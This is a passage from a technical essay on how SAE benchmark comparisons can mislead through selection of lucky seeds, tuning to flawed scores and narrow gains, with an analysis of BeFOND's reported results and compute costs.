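The comparison is especially unfair if the baseline gets a single run. If all 13 SAEs are equally good, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best of the researcher's 12 beats the baseline 12 times out of 13, or 92% of the time. Significance thresholds for a single comparison also produce too many false positives. If $\sigma$ is known, one new SAE beats an equally good baseline by more than $2.77\sigma$ only 2.5% of the time, but the best of 12 does so about 16% of the time.

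These figures include only reseed noise. In the Matryoshka panel, training seeds added about as much variance to SCR at N = 10 as movement between checkpoints did. The checkpoint variance should include reseed noise, so the total standard deviation would be at least $\sqrt{2} \times 0.008$, or 0.011, and the expected gain from picking the best of 12 would be at least 0.018.

How much of a winner's lead is real depends on the score. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed, the expected true quality $q$ of an SAE that scores $s$ is

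$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \bar{s} + r\,(s - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the SAEs tried and $r$ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. The four Matryoshka settings give rough values for $r$ of 0.09 for SCR at N = 10 and 0.27 for sae-probes at k = 1. If the winner is 0.02 above the average, the researcher should expect about 0.002 of that lead to be real on SCR and about 0.005 on sae-probes. The second figure is probably too low, because some of the movement between checkpoints is real improvement.

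The remedy is to train the winning setting again with a new seed and report only the new score.

### Tuning to a flaw

New seeds don't help when the score itself is wrong. Suppose a researcher uses TPP at N = 500 to choose how long to train. In Chanin's longest runs, this score fell during training, with the fitted lines dropping by 0.036 to 0.087 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens. For three of the four SAEs, the drop exceeds 0.039, the gap that counts as reliable for this score. The researcher would conclude that stopping early is better, although most other scores kept improving.

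TPP at N = 500 is also one of the more consistent scores. In the Matryoshka panel, the same setting won on all three training seeds. Chanin points out that because the score declines during training, the winning setting is just the one whose score fell least. Running more seeds would only make a researcher more confident in the result.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A score can track quality reasonably well among SAEs that nobody tuned for it. But tuning selects for whatever raises the score, and exploiting a flaw in the score may be easier than finding better features. The SAEBench team believes that dead latents made the early ReLU SAEs look better on absorption. If so, someone tuning for absorption alone would have had a reason to keep the training recipe that produced them.

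### Gains confined to the tested concepts

Absorption is also the best example of a possible narrow gain, because SAEBench measures it only on the first letters of words. A Matryoshka SAE protects a general latent from absorption by a specific one only if a prefix boundary separates them. Tuning the boundaries to improve the absorption score would therefore favor those that put letter latents in an early group and word latents in a later one.

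This could really reduce absorption for letters. But letters are common, and latents for rarer general concepts may end up later in the dictionary. A latent for "musical instrument" might share a group with a latent for "oboe". The nested loss would then do nothing to keep the general latent firing on "oboe", and the absorption score wouldn't show the problem.

Matryoshka leads on SCR and TPP, which use professions and products, so its advantage is probably not limited to spelling. Those scores don't show how much of the reduction in absorption carries over to other concepts, but an absorption test on animals, countries or punctuation would.

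### What researchers have observed

The evidence is most direct for luck, because Chanin measured the noise and showed that the top-scoring SAE among similar ones often changes with the seed. But researchers rarely publish how many runs they tried, so nobody can calculate how much selecting the best run contributed to a particular result.

Researchers have observed that some scores respond to the wrong things, such as when TPP declines with training or dead latents affect absorption. They have not shown that anyone tuned an SAE variant to such a flaw, deliberately or not.

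The narrow gain is an inference. In the closest observation, the smaller public Gemma SAE led on the original probing tasks but not on sae-probes. However, nobody had tuned those SAEs on the original tasks.

### Sweeps and frozen baselines

SAEBench recommends sweeping L0 and training comparable baselines. This makes it harder to report only a favourable sparsity level, but it doesn't limit how many versions of a new variant a researcher tries before running the sweep.

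Korznikov and colleagues offer their frozen SAEs as a minimal check for new variants. They trained each one with the same initial weights, data order and settings as the ordinary SAE, so the two differ only in which parts can learn. Comparing them can expose some flaws in a score. Suppose a new training setting raises RAVEL from 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE, and from 0.73 to 0.75 for the one whose decoder must stay close to its random starting point. Both gain 0.02, so the improvement doesn't depend on the decoder learning new directions freely.

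Comparing a variant with frozen baselines doesn't rule out a lucky result unless the author also repeats the runs. Korznikov and colleagues used one seed for their sweep over five L0 values and three seeds only at an L0 of 160. The comparison also can't show whether a gain is limited to the suite's tests, because the baselines are scored on the same tests.

### A comparison with a separate pilot run

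*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) deals with luck more directly. It compares BatchTopK and Matryoshka with a new method called BeFOND.

BeFOND has no encoder. It treats each latent as either on or off and estimates the probability $r_i$ that latent $i$ is on, refining the estimate over several steps for every input. In the simplest case, the log-odds $u_i$ of that probability change at the rate

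$$\dot{u}_i = \text{logit}(\pi_i) + d_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j - u_i$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the latent is on in general and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The sum makes latents compete. If another latent with a similar direction already explains the input, latent $i$ becomes less likely. Vafaii and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes the better explanation. With the lawn equally wet in both cases, a wet roof lowers BeFOND's probability for the sprinkler from 0.23 to 0.02. The best ordinary encoder they could fit lowers it only from 0.14 to 0.06.

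BeFOND also trains the decoder with the natural gradient. Ordinary gradient descent updates each latent in proportion to how often it fires, so the decoder learns rare features slowly. The natural gradient rescales the updates to compensate. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the decoder then learns rare and common features at the same rate.

They chose the baselines' sparsity in three steps:

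1. They ran a pilot with seed 0 to choose two L0 targets for each variant and width.
2. They trained SAEs at both targets with five new seeds.
3. For each type of test, they reported the target with the better five-seed average.

A lucky pilot run can't raise the final scores, because those come from different seeds. The last step picks the better of two targets, which slightly favours the baselines. If the targets are equally good, this choice should raise sae-probes accuracy by less than 0.001 with a five-seed average.

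These results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, after 50 million training tokens. Mean-field is another iterative method, but its decoder is trained with a standard optimiser. The Gemma Scope row shows the best of Google DeepMind's public SAEs at each width, which were trained on 4 or 8 billion tokens.

| | sae-probes, k = 1: 16,000 latents | 65,000 | 524,000 | RAVEL: 16,000 latents | 65,000 | 524,000 |
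|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.743 |
| Mean-field | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.773 | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.756 |

The standard deviation of scores across training seeds is 0.005 or less, except for mean-field at the largest width. BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is therefore far too large to be seed noise at any width. On sae-probes, its lead over the other newly trained SAEs is also clear at 524,000 latents, but at 16,000 it is only 0.003, about the same as the standard deviation. The best Gemma Scope SAEs score slightly higher than BeFOND on sae-probes at 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

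The result here also depends on the measure. When scored by AUC instead of accuracy, BatchTopK beats BeFOND at k = 1 up to 131,000 latents. BeFOND's latents are close to on-or-off, so they probably give only a coarse ranking of texts.

Vafaii and colleagues also emphasise that at 524,000 latents, BeFOND matches Gemma Scope on sae-probes after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. But BatchTopK and Matryoshka also match Gemma Scope at that width after 50 million tokens, so most of the saving isn't specific to BeFOND. All the newly trained SAEs also used whitened inputs, which are activations rescaled to vary equally in every direction, and the whitening statistics came from 500 million tokens.

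The same results provide a rare five-seed comparison of Matryoshka and BatchTopK. On sae-probes accuracy at k = 1, the two differ by at most 0.002 at any width. On RAVEL, BatchTopK leads by 0.008 at 65,000 latents, but its L0 target is 800 and Matryoshka's is 400. With both at 400, the scores are 0.740 and 0.737, a difference within the noise. Matryoshka's reported advantage on RAVEL at lower L0s doesn't appear at an L0 target of 400.

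### What the pilot leaves open

The pilot used a separate seed but presumably the same tasks as the final comparison, so the chosen L0s could still suit a flaw in a score or a narrow set of concepts. The reported scores came from target L0s of 400 to 800 for BatchTopK and 200 to 400 for Matryoshka, whereas researchers normally use 20 to 200. Neither sae-probes nor RAVEL measures how many latents a person would have to read. An L0 of 800 may be fair to BatchTopK in this comparison, but it would be impractical for anyone reading latents by hand.

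BeFOND's own settings leave more room for selection. BeFOND has three seeds instead of five, and the main results table doesn't give its L0. Several of its training settings change at 524,000 latents, where its scores are highest, so its improvement with width may come partly from those changes. If the team chose the settings by looking at the reported scores from the same seeds, some of the lead is luck, although luck couldn't account for a 0.08 lead on RAVEL.

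The comparison covers one layer of one model and leaves out absorption, SCR, TPP and automated interpretability. Leaving out SCR and TPP follows the advice of Chanin, a co-author, but the results therefore don't cover the scores on which Matryoshka leads most clearly.

The paper's experiments on artificial data show how much the tuning of baselines can matter. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on SynthSAEBench, one for each true feature. They then trained the baselines again with better recipes, which revived dead latents or kept them from dying, lowered the learning rate towards the end and used different L0 targets. These are the MCCs for seed 0:

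| | Original recipe | Improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.484 | 0.861 |
| BatchTopK | 0.535 | 0.812 |
| Matryoshka | 0.590 | 0.841 |

BeFOND scores about 0.90. Its lead over JumpReLU is more than 0.41 with the original recipe and less than 0.04 with the improved one, which also moves JumpReLU from last to first among the three baselines. Nearly half of JumpReLU's latents were dead in the original run. Comparing a carefully tuned new variant with others at default settings can therefore be misleading, even with many seeds.

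### What better comparisons cost

Chanin reports that training an SAE with 32,768 latents on 300 million tokens takes about 3 hours on an H100. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL each take 20 to 40 minutes, and sae-probes and the reconstruction scores take 5 to 15 minutes each once the activations are stored. Evaluating one SAE therefore takes roughly 1.5 to just over 3 hours, and the judge model for automated interpretability costs at most about $1.50.

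Comparing two variants at four L0s would then cost:

| Design | SAEs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One seed, all scores | 8 | 36 to 49 |
| Three seeds, all scores | 24 | 108 to 148 |
| Three seeds, only sae-probes, RAVEL and reconstruction | 24 | 84 to 100 |

Running three seeds triples the compute time, but the total is still well below the 500 to 650 hours that Chanin spent evaluating checkpoints. Dropping the less reliable scores cuts the compute time by about a quarter to a third. Frozen baselines take as long as any other SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100, an older chip, for each SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

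Slower methods are harder to replicate, and BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to train on the same number of tokens. At the measured speed, one BeFOND run with 524,000 latents and 50 million tokens would take about 110 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer H200 chips, compared with about 8 for BatchTopK. In the same GPU time, BatchTopK could train on about 700 million tokens instead of 50 million, though Gemma Scope's scores suggest that more data alone wouldn't close the gap on RAVEL.

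Researchers could guard against narrow gains without extra training by tuning on half of the 113 sae-probes datasets and reporting results on the other half. Keeping closely related datasets in the same half would help prevent a concept used for tuning from reappearing in the final test.
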